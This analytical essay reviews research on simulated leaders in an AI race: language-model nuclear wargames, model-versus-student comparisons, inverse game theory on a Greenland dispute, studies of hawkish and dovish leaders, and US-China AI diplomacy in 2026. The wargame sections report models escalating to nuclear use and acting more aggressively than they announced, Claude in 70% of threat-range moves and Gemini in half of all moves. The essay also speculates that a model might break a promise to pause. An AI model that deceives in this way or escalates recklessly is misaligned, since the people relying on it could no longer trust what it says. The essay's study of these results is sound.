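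Every model played both leaders, and Payne reports that each kept its distinctive style whichever leader it played. His design can therefore separate the effect of the model from the effect of the part it was given. But President Alpha always had the larger nuclear arsenal and the smaller army, and was always the aggressor, an odd role for a leader whose main concerns include avoiding war. If Alpha and Beta behaved differently, the reason could be their personalities or any of these circumstances.

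The models' influence is clearest in a scenario where allies are watching to see whether each leader backs down. When Claude played Gemini, the crisis reached a threat to destroy cities (scored at 850) and ended after 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration (scored at 125), and the game ran to its 40-turn limit. Both games used the same leader profiles and military forces, but each result comes from a single game.

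The models also supplied parts of a leader's character that the briefs left open. Gemini overestimated its rivals' aggression by an average of 55 points on Payne's scale, while GPT-5.2 underestimated it by 43. In this report's terms, they played the same profiles with different levels of threat perception. Their actions matched their announcements 75% of the time for GPT-5.2, 72% for Claude and 50% for Gemini. Claude was reliable in minor matters, but in the range that includes most nuclear threats and the first tactical strikes, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. In an AI race, a similar model might keep small promises about sharing research but break a promise to pause.

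Payne calls Gemini "The Madman", partly because it described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool. But several of the remarks he quotes echo Premier Beta's profile, which calls the leader unpredictable and describes his style as "intuitive with bravado". According to a footnote, one remark he attributes to Gemini comes from a game in which Claude played against itself. The low rate at which Gemini's actions matched its announcements is better evidence of a tendency, because it is based on what the model did.

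No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne suggests that training may make models unable to capitulate, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules offer a simpler explanation. The side that takes the more escalatory action usually gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game. A leader who de-escalates while the rival escalates loses territory immediately, so the game favours hawkish leaders regardless of who plays them.

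### The effect of a deadline

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline apart from the 40-turn limit. In the other 12, the scenario announced that the contest would end after 12 to 20 turns. The table leaves games between copies of one model out of the wins:

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
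| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Claude and Gemini escalated about as much with a deadline as without one, but GPT-5.2 escalated much more with one. In the open-ended games, it resembled a leader who avoids escalation even at some loss to their country, much like an internationalist. In the deadline games, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time. It reached strategic nuclear war in two games, both times partly by accident. It had chosen actions scored at 950 and 725, and a rule that sometimes makes an action more severe than intended raised them to strategic nuclear war.

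Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people rate highly. On this view, training sets a high threshold for aggression, but the model can cross it when defeat looks certain. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

The deadline may not be the whole cause, because Payne used different scenarios for the two sets of games. The open-ended games concern alliances and shifts in power. Two of the four deadline scenarios threaten the leader with annihilation or the overthrow of the regime, and one of those two includes the statement that success "requires decisive nuclear action". A model that attacks after reading this may be responding to the instruction rather than the deadline.

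The contest over mineral deposits is better evidence for a deadline effect, since nobody's survival is at stake. GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both of its games there, and its reasoning in one was that there was "no future turn to recover". But the side ahead at the end takes everything, which also raises the stakes. Payne also says that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when no deadline was enforced. That would be the right comparison, but his list of open-ended games doesn't include that scenario.

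The number of games is small too. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against other models, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The change in its average action is more convincing than the change in its wins. Payne says that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings with confidence. He also expected newer versions to replace the models soon, and they have. The paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared.

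The same problem could arise in a simulated AI race. A language model may seem restrained while AGI is distant, then abandon safety work when it reads an intelligence report that the rival will finish in two turns. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a rational leader has a reason to do this, so the designer needs to know whether the language model is responding to the incentives or to the urgent wording. Running the scenario without an end date, with one, and with the same date in calmer words would help distinguish the two.

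### Similar to people at first

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (March 2026) compares six models with students in American university courses. The students had played four simulations: a Middle East crisis, a confrontation over Taiwan, a dispute in the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group played one country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. The models received the same background material and options.

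In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time, with Gemini and Claude matching them most often. In the second round, which the wildfire simulation did not have, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round.

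This does not show that the models behaved in ways people would not. The 63 first-round decisions correspond to 21 roles with three choices each, so each of a model's choices could be compared with only one group's answer. A second group of students might also have disagreed with the first. Comparing several groups in the same role would show how much agreement a designer could reasonably expect.

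All six models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, and the students also escalated, though moderately. Yet the models mostly explained their choices in terms of stability, coordination and reducing risk, and rarely reasoned adversarially. Another model, GPT-4o, categorized these explanations, and people checked only some of its classifications. Even so, a designer who identified leaders by what they say could mistake an escalating leader for an internationalist.

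Payne's models explained their choices very differently. They wrote about exploiting weakness and breaking a rival's resolve, but his prompts asked them to judge the rival's credibility and justify the risks they took. The style of an explanation may therefore depend more on the question than on the model. Agreement with the students was highest in the wildfire simulation and lowest in the Arctic one, so a model's success in a cooperative exercise is weak support for using it in a race between rivals.

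### Working backwards from choices to preferences

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (May 2026) uses the Greenland Sovereignty Game to try to infer the preferences behind a model's choices. Eight models take turns playing the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over American attempts to acquire Greenland. In each of a game's five rounds, every player picks one of eight actions, such as making an offer, appealing to an institution, applying economic pressure or conceding.

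The method, called inverse game theory, assumes that a player gives each action a value:

value = *α* × own gain + *β* × *κ* × other's gain − *γ* × gap between the gains − *δ* × norm broken − *η* × promise broken

The five preferences are:

- ***α*, self-interest:** how much the player values its own material or strategic gain.
- ***β*, reciprocity:** how strongly it rewards cooperation and punishes hostility. The term *κ* is 1 if the other side's latest action was cooperative, −1 if it was escalatory and 0 if it was neutral.
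- ***γ*, inequality aversion:** how much it dislikes one side gaining more than the other.
- ***δ*, respect for norms:** how much it minds breaking laws, treaties or rules about sovereignty.
- ***η*, consistency:** how much it minds going back on its earlier commitments.

The chance of choosing an action rises exponentially with its value. Suppose two actions are identical except that one breaks a norm. A player with a *δ* of 1 chooses the lawful one about 2.7 times as often as the other, and a player with a *δ* of 2 chooses it about 7.4 times as often. If *δ* is negative, the player chooses the unlawful one more often. The researchers record what each model chose and search for the five numbers that make those choices most likely. From the games in English, they estimated:

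| | *α* | *β* | *γ* | *δ* | *η* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.55 | 1.51 | 1.88 | 4.64 | 2.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.82 | 1.23 | 2.97 | 1.89 | 1.20 |
| Grok 4.2 | 2.81 | 0.22 | 1.19 | 1.82 | 2.77 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.79 | 0.15 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 2.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.50 | 1.12 | 3.25 | 1.06 | 2.00 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5.00 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 0.56 | 1.48 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2.65 | 0.24 | 4.58 | −0.62 | 0.49 |
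| Kimi K2.6 | 2.19 | 0.19 | 5.00 | −1.17 | 0.30 |

The order of the models and the sign of each figure are more reliable than the exact values. When the researchers tested the method on artificial choices with known preferences, the errors ranged from 56% of the true range for *δ* to 106% for *η*. The two values of 5.00 are the highest the method allows.

A model's respect for norms (*δ*) matches how often it escalates better than its self-interest (*α*) does. Claude has the highest *δ* and escalated least, in 8.4% of its moves, while Kimi has the lowest and escalated most, in 31.7%. Yet Kimi also has the lowest *α*, well below Claude's. But if most of the actions that count as breaking a norm are also escalatory, *δ* partly measures escalation itself.

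The model's *β* may matter most for a designer who wants a pragmatist. It is above 1 for four models and below 0.25 for the other four, which suggests that the second group responds much less to the other side's latest behavior. A brief that tells one of these less responsive models to answer the rival's conduct would have to change the model's usual behavior more.

The researchers' theory predicts cooperation when 3*β* + 4*γ* is greater than *α*. All eight models meet this condition. Kimi is the most escalatory, yet it meets the condition by the widest margin, with 3*β* + 4*γ* at about 20.6 and *α* at about 2.2. The researchers conclude that the condition is necessary but not sufficient, but their results cannot show that it is necessary because none of the models fails it.

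The wording of the scenario mattered about as much as the choice of model. Players escalated in 10.7% of moves in the basic version and 28.6% when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. The rate was 10.9% when the prompt instead emphasised international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. Every model responded to the threat of coercion, but Kimi's score on an index combining escalation, dishonesty and norm-breaking rose about 12 times as much as Claude's. A designer who tested only one of these models would misjudge how much a threatening scenario affects leaders.

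The researchers expected more escalation when Russia was instructed to play a spoiler, a country that benefits from division among the others. Instead, escalation was lower with the spoiler (16.1%) than without it (22.2%). The researchers suggest that an obvious troublemaker may lead the other players to coordinate on restraint. Making one leader more hawkish might therefore not intensify a three-country race overall.

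The researchers warn that their estimates describe a model given a role prompt, not a state, so "Denmark" may have different preferences if another model plays it. The estimates in the table also combine all six roles, so they can't show whether Kimi plays an American president differently from a Greenlandic leader, which is what a designer of leader types would most want to know.

A more basic problem is that the named model did not play many of the games. Of the 3,615 game files, the researchers classify 1,160 as mock games, in which a stand-in program produced the moves, and another 270 as uncertain. They base their main conclusions on the English games, but by their own counts 317 of these, about 12%, are mock games.

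The problem is worse for the paper's claim that only DeepSeek, Claude and Kimi found a peaceful way for the United States to acquire Greenland. Of the 58 games that ended this way, 49 were in Danish or Chinese. The researchers classify none of the games in those languages as real, so the claim may describe the stand-in program more than the three models.

When a model failed to answer, the simulator recorded a cooperative offer, so technical failures such as an unreliable connection would make a leader look friendlier. The simulator did this in roughly 3% of cases in the real English games. A designer can avoid the problem by recording a failed call as missing or running the turn again.

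### A race between AI companies

None of these games is about building AI, but the AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation (May 2026) is. It features four AI firms, each played by the firm's own model. Outside shocks disrupt the race, and judges assess the play. The models play companies, so the simulation can provide little evidence about how a president would treat a foreign rival.

Matching each firm with its own model makes the game vivid, but the effects of the model and the role can't then be separated. If one firm neglects safety, the cause could be its position in the race, what the model has learned about the company, or the model's usual behaviour. Four sets of games would be enough for the models to rotate so that each plays every firm once. If the neglect followed one model from firm to firm, the designer would know that the model's usual behaviour was the cause.

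The simulation also lasts only three turns, so its observations are tentative. As in the Richardson example, a short game can hide much of the difference between players, and a firm that responds to its rivals' conduct can do so only twice. If the judges are language models, they have tendencies of their own, so a second panel should score the same games before anyone concludes that one firm was more responsible than another.

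## How well the three types fit real leaders

Nobody has measured a president's *k* or enmity, so the values designers give hawks, pragmatists and internationalists are guesses. Research on real leaders can narrow these guesses, although most of it is about war and diplomacy rather than AI.

### Whether the leader matters

The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam compiled the life histories of more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004. In a 2014 article, they compared these backgrounds with the record of militarized disputes, which range from threats of force to war. The leaders most likely to start disputes and wars had served in the armed forces without seeing combat, or had once been rebels.

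A pattern across thousands of leaders is weak evidence about any one of them, and it may not hold for simulated leaders. Professional backgrounds made no significant difference in Lamparth and colleagues' game, so adding a line such as "former officer, no combat" to a simulated president's persona may not change how the president behaves.

In *Leaders at War* (2011), Elizabeth Saunders compared Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson by their beliefs rather than their biographies. She measured those beliefs using evidence from before each man became president, so that his decisions in office could not affect the results. Kennedy tended to trace threats to how other states were governed, and he favoured interventions that tried to remake their institutions. Eisenhower and Johnson paid more attention to how other states behaved abroad, and their interventions aimed for less institutional change.

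Her distinction resembles the one between *g* and *k* in Richardson's equations. A president who fears China because of its political system has a standing grievance that no inspection can remove, while one who fears what China is doing with AI should relax if China slows down.

None of the three settings covers self-monitoring, the tendency to adjust one's behaviour to how others will see it. In *Who Fights for Reputation* (2018), Keren Yarhi-Milo used surveys, statistics on American presidents and archival studies of Carter, Reagan and Clinton, and found that high self-monitors were more willing to use force to protect a reputation for resolve. She classes both Carter and Clinton as doves, but only Clinton as a high self-monitor. In an AI race, a high self-monitor might react more strongly to a public breach of an agreement than to the same breach reported by spies. To represent this, the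 game would have to record who knows about each breach.

*Hawks and Doves Reconsidered* tested whether democratic leaders' foreign policy positions help explain which democracies started militarized disputes between 1951 and 2000, and found some evidence of a link.

This kind of link can appear even if leaders have no influence, because voters may choose hawks when the world is already dangerous. Suppose that half of all years are tense and half are calm, and that a state starts a dispute in 30% of tense years and 10% of calm ones, whoever governs. If hawks govern in 80% of the tense years and 20% of the calm ones, disputes occur in 26% of the hawks' years and 14% of the doves'. A designer who copied those rates into a game would make hawks almost twice as aggressive as doves, even though the choice of leader had no effect on disputes. Comparing leaders who faced similar crises, as Saunders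 did, reduces this problem but leaves very few cases.

### The case for position and institutions

Many scholars of international relations think that a state's position explains more of its behaviour than its leader does. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the prospect of one state gaining dominance through superintelligence could set off an intense security dilemma between the United States and China. That pressure would affect anyone in office, and it predates the current president's return. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

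Abraham and colleagues' payoffs show how both views can be right. With the figures used earlier, acceleration is the better reply to restraint whenever a president puts the shared danger below 16. Replacing a president who puts it at 5 with one who puts it at 15 therefore has no effect, but a further rise to 17 makes restraint the better reply and can change the outcome. Gruetzemacher's remark that races are very sensitive to changes of power in Washington would then be true only when the situation is finely balanced.

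Rendall and colleagues also give two reasons to doubt that a country's position in the race alone determines how its leaders act. First, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can disagree about who is ahead, and how a leader perceives the threat can make a difference. Second, they judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, even though it faces the same rivalry. Its position as the follower may partly explain this, but its leaders' views may also contribute.

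Institutions could matter by shaping what leaders believe or by limiting what they can do. In *The microfoundations of normative democratic peace theory*, Bakker used experiments in the United States, Russia and China to test whether life in a liberal democracy makes decision-makers more peaceful. Neither regime type nor liberal norms had the predicted effect. This counts against giving an American leader a milder temperament than a Chinese one by default. The result does not bear on limits on power, such as a legislature that can reject a treaty, and research on hawks and doves suggests that those limits matter a great deal.

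### Why hawks can find it easier to make peace

Richard Nixon built his career on anti-communism and then went to China in 1972. The usual explanation for his success at home is that voters trusted him not to give too much away. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, set out the logic in a model of arms control. Each politician divides the nation's resources between military effort and everything else, and values the result as:

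payoff = (1 − own effort) + hawkishness × own effort / (own effort + rival's effort)

Hawkishness here is the weight a politician puts on gains against the rival compared with consumption at home. Suppose that a treaty would cut the president's effort from 0.25 to 0.20 and the rival's from 0.20 to 0.10, but that a cheating rival would stay at 0.20. With a hawkishness of 1.5 for one president and 0.5 for another, the payoffs are:

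| | No treaty | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1.58 | 1.80 | 1.55 |
| Dove | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.05 |

The hawk gains from signing only if the rival complies, while the dove gains either way because the dove already wanted to spend less on arms. In the model, the president knows whether the rival can be trusted, but most legislators do not. If they initially see a 50% chance that the rival will comply, they can infer from a hawk's signature that it will, but they have no reason to change their estimate when a dove signs.

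Kreps and colleagues argue that doves can still get treaties ratified, but must make larger concessions than hawks do. To win over well-informed hawks in the legislature, they usually have to promise more defence spending in areas the treaty does not cover. George W. Bush had no trouble getting his 2002 arms treaty with Russia ratified, whereas Barack Obama had to agree to a major nuclear modernization to get New START through the Senate. An internationalist president in an AI game might similarly have to accept a larger military AI budget to win support for limits on AGI. A game that counted only the treaty would overstate how much the race had slowed.

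A hawkish president's signature may reassure legislators less on an AI agreement than on a missile agreement. A president has intelligence agencies to count a rival's warheads, but relies heavily on AI companies to judge how dangerous a new system is, and so may know little more than the legislators do.

#### The survey experiment

Mattes and Weeks (2018) tested the public's side of the argument on a representative sample of 1,200 American citizens in April and May 2017. All respondents read about a fictional President Richards in 2027, during great tension with China in the Arctic. The researchers randomly varied whether the text described him as a hawk or a dove, and as a Democrat or a Republican. Half then read that he had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises in the Arctic, and the other half read that he had kept existing policy.

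The conciliatory gesture was unpopular whoever made it. Compared with keeping to existing policy, it raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dovish president and by 12 for a hawkish one. The respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, both presidents lost support, and the dove lost more. If China responded with friendship, the hawk gained approval, but the dove still lost support.

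Mattes and Weeks found two reasons for the gap. People were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when it came from a hawk, and they were more likely to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019), a later journal article, describes a series of such experiments and also concludes that hawks are better placed domestically to begin a rapprochement.

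Because the descriptions were randomly assigned, the danger of the times cannot explain the difference, as it might in historical data. But the experiment measured Americans' approval of an invented president. A real president has a longer record, which people may interpret differently. When Mattes and Weeks suggested in 2018 that the advantage might help Donald Trump in talks with North Korea, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz published a reply doubting that he had it. Given the hawk's 12-point loss, a hawk who cared only about approval would leave the troops where they were unless the gesture seemed likely to work.

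#### The problem with a fixed penalty

Many designers would give a hawk a fixed penalty in diplomacy, perhaps by subtracting 20 points from the chance that any agreement succeeds. The research suggests splitting that number into the chance that a leader makes an offer, the chance that the leader's own country supports it and the chance that the rival accepts. With invented figures:

| | Makes an offer | Wins support at home | Rival accepts | Agreement overall | Agreement once offered |
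|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 20% | 90% | 50% | 9% | 45% |
| Dove | 80% | 50% | 70% | 28% | 35% |

Hawks make fewer agreements in total than other leaders, but their offers are more likely to lead to one. A fixed penalty gets the total roughly right but wrongly makes a hawk's offer less likely to succeed than another leader's. Players would learn to ignore a hawk's offers even when they deserved attention.

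The figures for the rival's acceptance favour the dove because foreigners have reason to doubt a hawk who suddenly offers peace. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, cites two studies that found doves to be attractive partners for foreign governments and publics. He argues that the balance between this advantage and a hawk's credibility at home depends on elections. A hawk's credibility is valuable in a democracy because the leader has to persuade voters. Autocrats don't have to, and the officials who can restrain them usually know enough about foreign affairs to judge a deal for themselves, so a dove in an autocracy is free to pursue peace.

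Goldfien's examples are Ronald Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev, and Menachem Begin with Anwar Sadat. Sadat flew to Jerusalem in 1977 despite protests and the resignation of senior aides. Begin's reputation as a hardliner helped persuade Israelis to give up the Sinai peninsula. Just before the Israeli parliament voted on the Camp David accords, 75% of the public supported them.

In a game between the United States and China, the theory implies that an agreement is most likely with a hawk in Washington and a dove in Beijing, and least likely with the reverse. Swapping the two leaders should therefore change the result, which cannot happen if hawkishness has the same effect in both capitals. The evidence is still limited, because both of Goldfien's cases ended in rapprochement. They show how such a pairing can work but not how often it fails, and he calls for a study of all rivalries. A dove also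 need not be an internationalist, since a leader can favour compromise without wanting joint rules.

### American and Chinese conduct on AI in 2026

In June 2026, President Xi Jinping warned of a "loss of control" of AI, and in July he called on countries to work together to keep it under human control. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that his government still rejected calls to slow down. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS that Beijing saw a slowdown as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. In mid-September, President Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that whoever wins AI wins.

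Later that month, the two leaders met in Washington and agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 29 September, AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign, according to an opinion article in The Jakarta Post.

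The White House had said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would cover testing advanced models before release and ways to keep humans in control. He did not say whether the incident channel was working (VOA, 2026, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*).

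Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Whether this was the promised exchange depends on what counts as one, since no outlet appears to have reported a separate formal round of the dialogue by late November. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. At the wider summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and also that "we have to be careful" with it.

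The cooperation came days after Washington tightened controls on the technology China needs for AI. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, while Xi broke with decades of practice to welcome Trump at the airport.

The three types would predict these acts as follows:

| Act | Hawk | Pragmatist | Internationalist |
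|---|---|---|---|
| Trump resists new guardrails | Likely | Likely if China is not slowing down | Unlikely |
| Both agree on a dialogue and incident channel | Possible, since neither slows the race | Likely | Likely, as a first step |
| AI firms sign Trump's voluntary accord | Possible, since it binds nobody | Possible | Possible, but too weak to satisfy this leader |
| Washington tightens chip controls | Likely | Likely as a reply or a bargaining move | Unlikely |
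| Xi warns of loss of control | Possible for a hawk who fears accidents | Possible | Likely |
| China rejects a slowdown | Likely | Likely if the terms favour the United States | Unlikely, unless the terms are unequal |
| Both endorse human control of military AI | Possible while it is unwritten | Likely | Likely, but with a written text and inspections |

### What the record can reveal about type

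None of the three types in the table fits either leader's conduct perfectly, and several acts fit all three. Agreeing to a hotline, for example, is weak evidence of internationalism because a leader gives up little by doing so, and even a hawk who wants to win the race wants to avoid starting a war by accident.

Mixed behaviour also tends to make any leader look like a pragmatist. Suppose a fictional president is equally likely to be each type. Suppose also that the chance of resisting guardrails is 90% for a hawk, 50% for a pragmatist and 10% for an internationalist, and that the chance of agreeing to a hotline is 30%, 70% and 90% respectively. If the president does both, the chance of each type becomes 38% for a hawk, 49% for a pragmatist and 13% for an internationalist. The pragmatist is the most likely type only because its probabilities lie in the middle, even though nothing in the story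 shows the president responding to a rival.

Better evidence would be a policy that changes when the other side's policy does. In trade, Beijing has tied larger purchases of American farm goods to matching tariff cuts, VOA reports. On AI, neither government has publicly offered to slow down if the other does, so it is hard to know how either would respond to such an offer. A leader may bargain case by case over soybeans but treat AI as a contest to win, in which case it would be wrong to give that leader the same diplomatic posture on every subject.

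A government's acts may also not reflect its leader's own choices. An economist told The Straits Times that Beijing saw divisions within the American administration behind the latest chip controls. If officials pushed through a policy that the president would not have chosen, it would not be evidence of his type. Xi's government is less open about its disagreements, so it may look more unified than it is. Trump himself put great weight on personality. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, he tells Xi that there will never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Before the summit, Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, an American research institute, told VOA that a new Congress could complicate policy towards China through hearings and investigations, but that Trump's preferences would remain influential.

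Some AI policy proposals fit none of the types. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country keeps advancing AI but also reduces the risks for its own security, whatever the other does. A leader who followed this policy would resemble the safety-minded hawk in the Richardson example. Xi's warnings and his government's refusal to slow down are compatible with this policy, but they do not prove that he follows it.

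### Leaders who change

Reagan entered office in 1981 as a hardliner and left as a strong supporter of arms control. In 1988, he said his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era. A game that gave him one fixed type would not have represented both the confrontation earlier in his presidency and the end of the Cold War.

Trump's policy towards China raises the same question. Responsible Statecraft's *Trump vs. his China hawks* describes a president who led a turn towards confrontation in his first term and alarmed China hawks with a softer approach in his second. An article in War on the Rocks acknowledges that he lifted restrictions on chip sales, but notes that in both terms he left the American military posture in East Asia intact, which it calls a "hawkish status quo". On that reading, he may have been a hawk on defence and a dealmaker on technology all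 along. The chip controls of November 2026 also make it harder to argue that he simply softened.

A leader's conduct can change because their beliefs have changed, because the situation has changed, or because they were always ready to respond to the rival. Any of these could explain Reagan's change, since Gorbachev's arrival gave him a very different counterpart. A simulation needs different rules for each explanation. If beliefs change, the leader's threat perception or grievance has to change during play. If only the situation changes, the leader's settings can stay fixed while the payoffs change. If the leader was responsive from the start, the designer chose the wrong type.

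If leaders can change type, the types can be used to explain anything. Kreps and colleagues point out that if leaders regularly act against type, the words "hawk" and "dove" lose their meaning. A designer can guard against this by fitting a leader's settings to one period and using them to predict the next. The Group of 20 summit planned for Miami in December 2026, where Trump and Xi expected to meet again, would allow such a test. A hawk would keep the understanding on military AI unwritten and the chip controls in place. A pragmatist would trade some of the controls for a Chinese concession, and an internationalist would press for a written text with inspections. The designer would have to record these predictions before the meeting, because almost any outcome can be made to fit a type afterwards.
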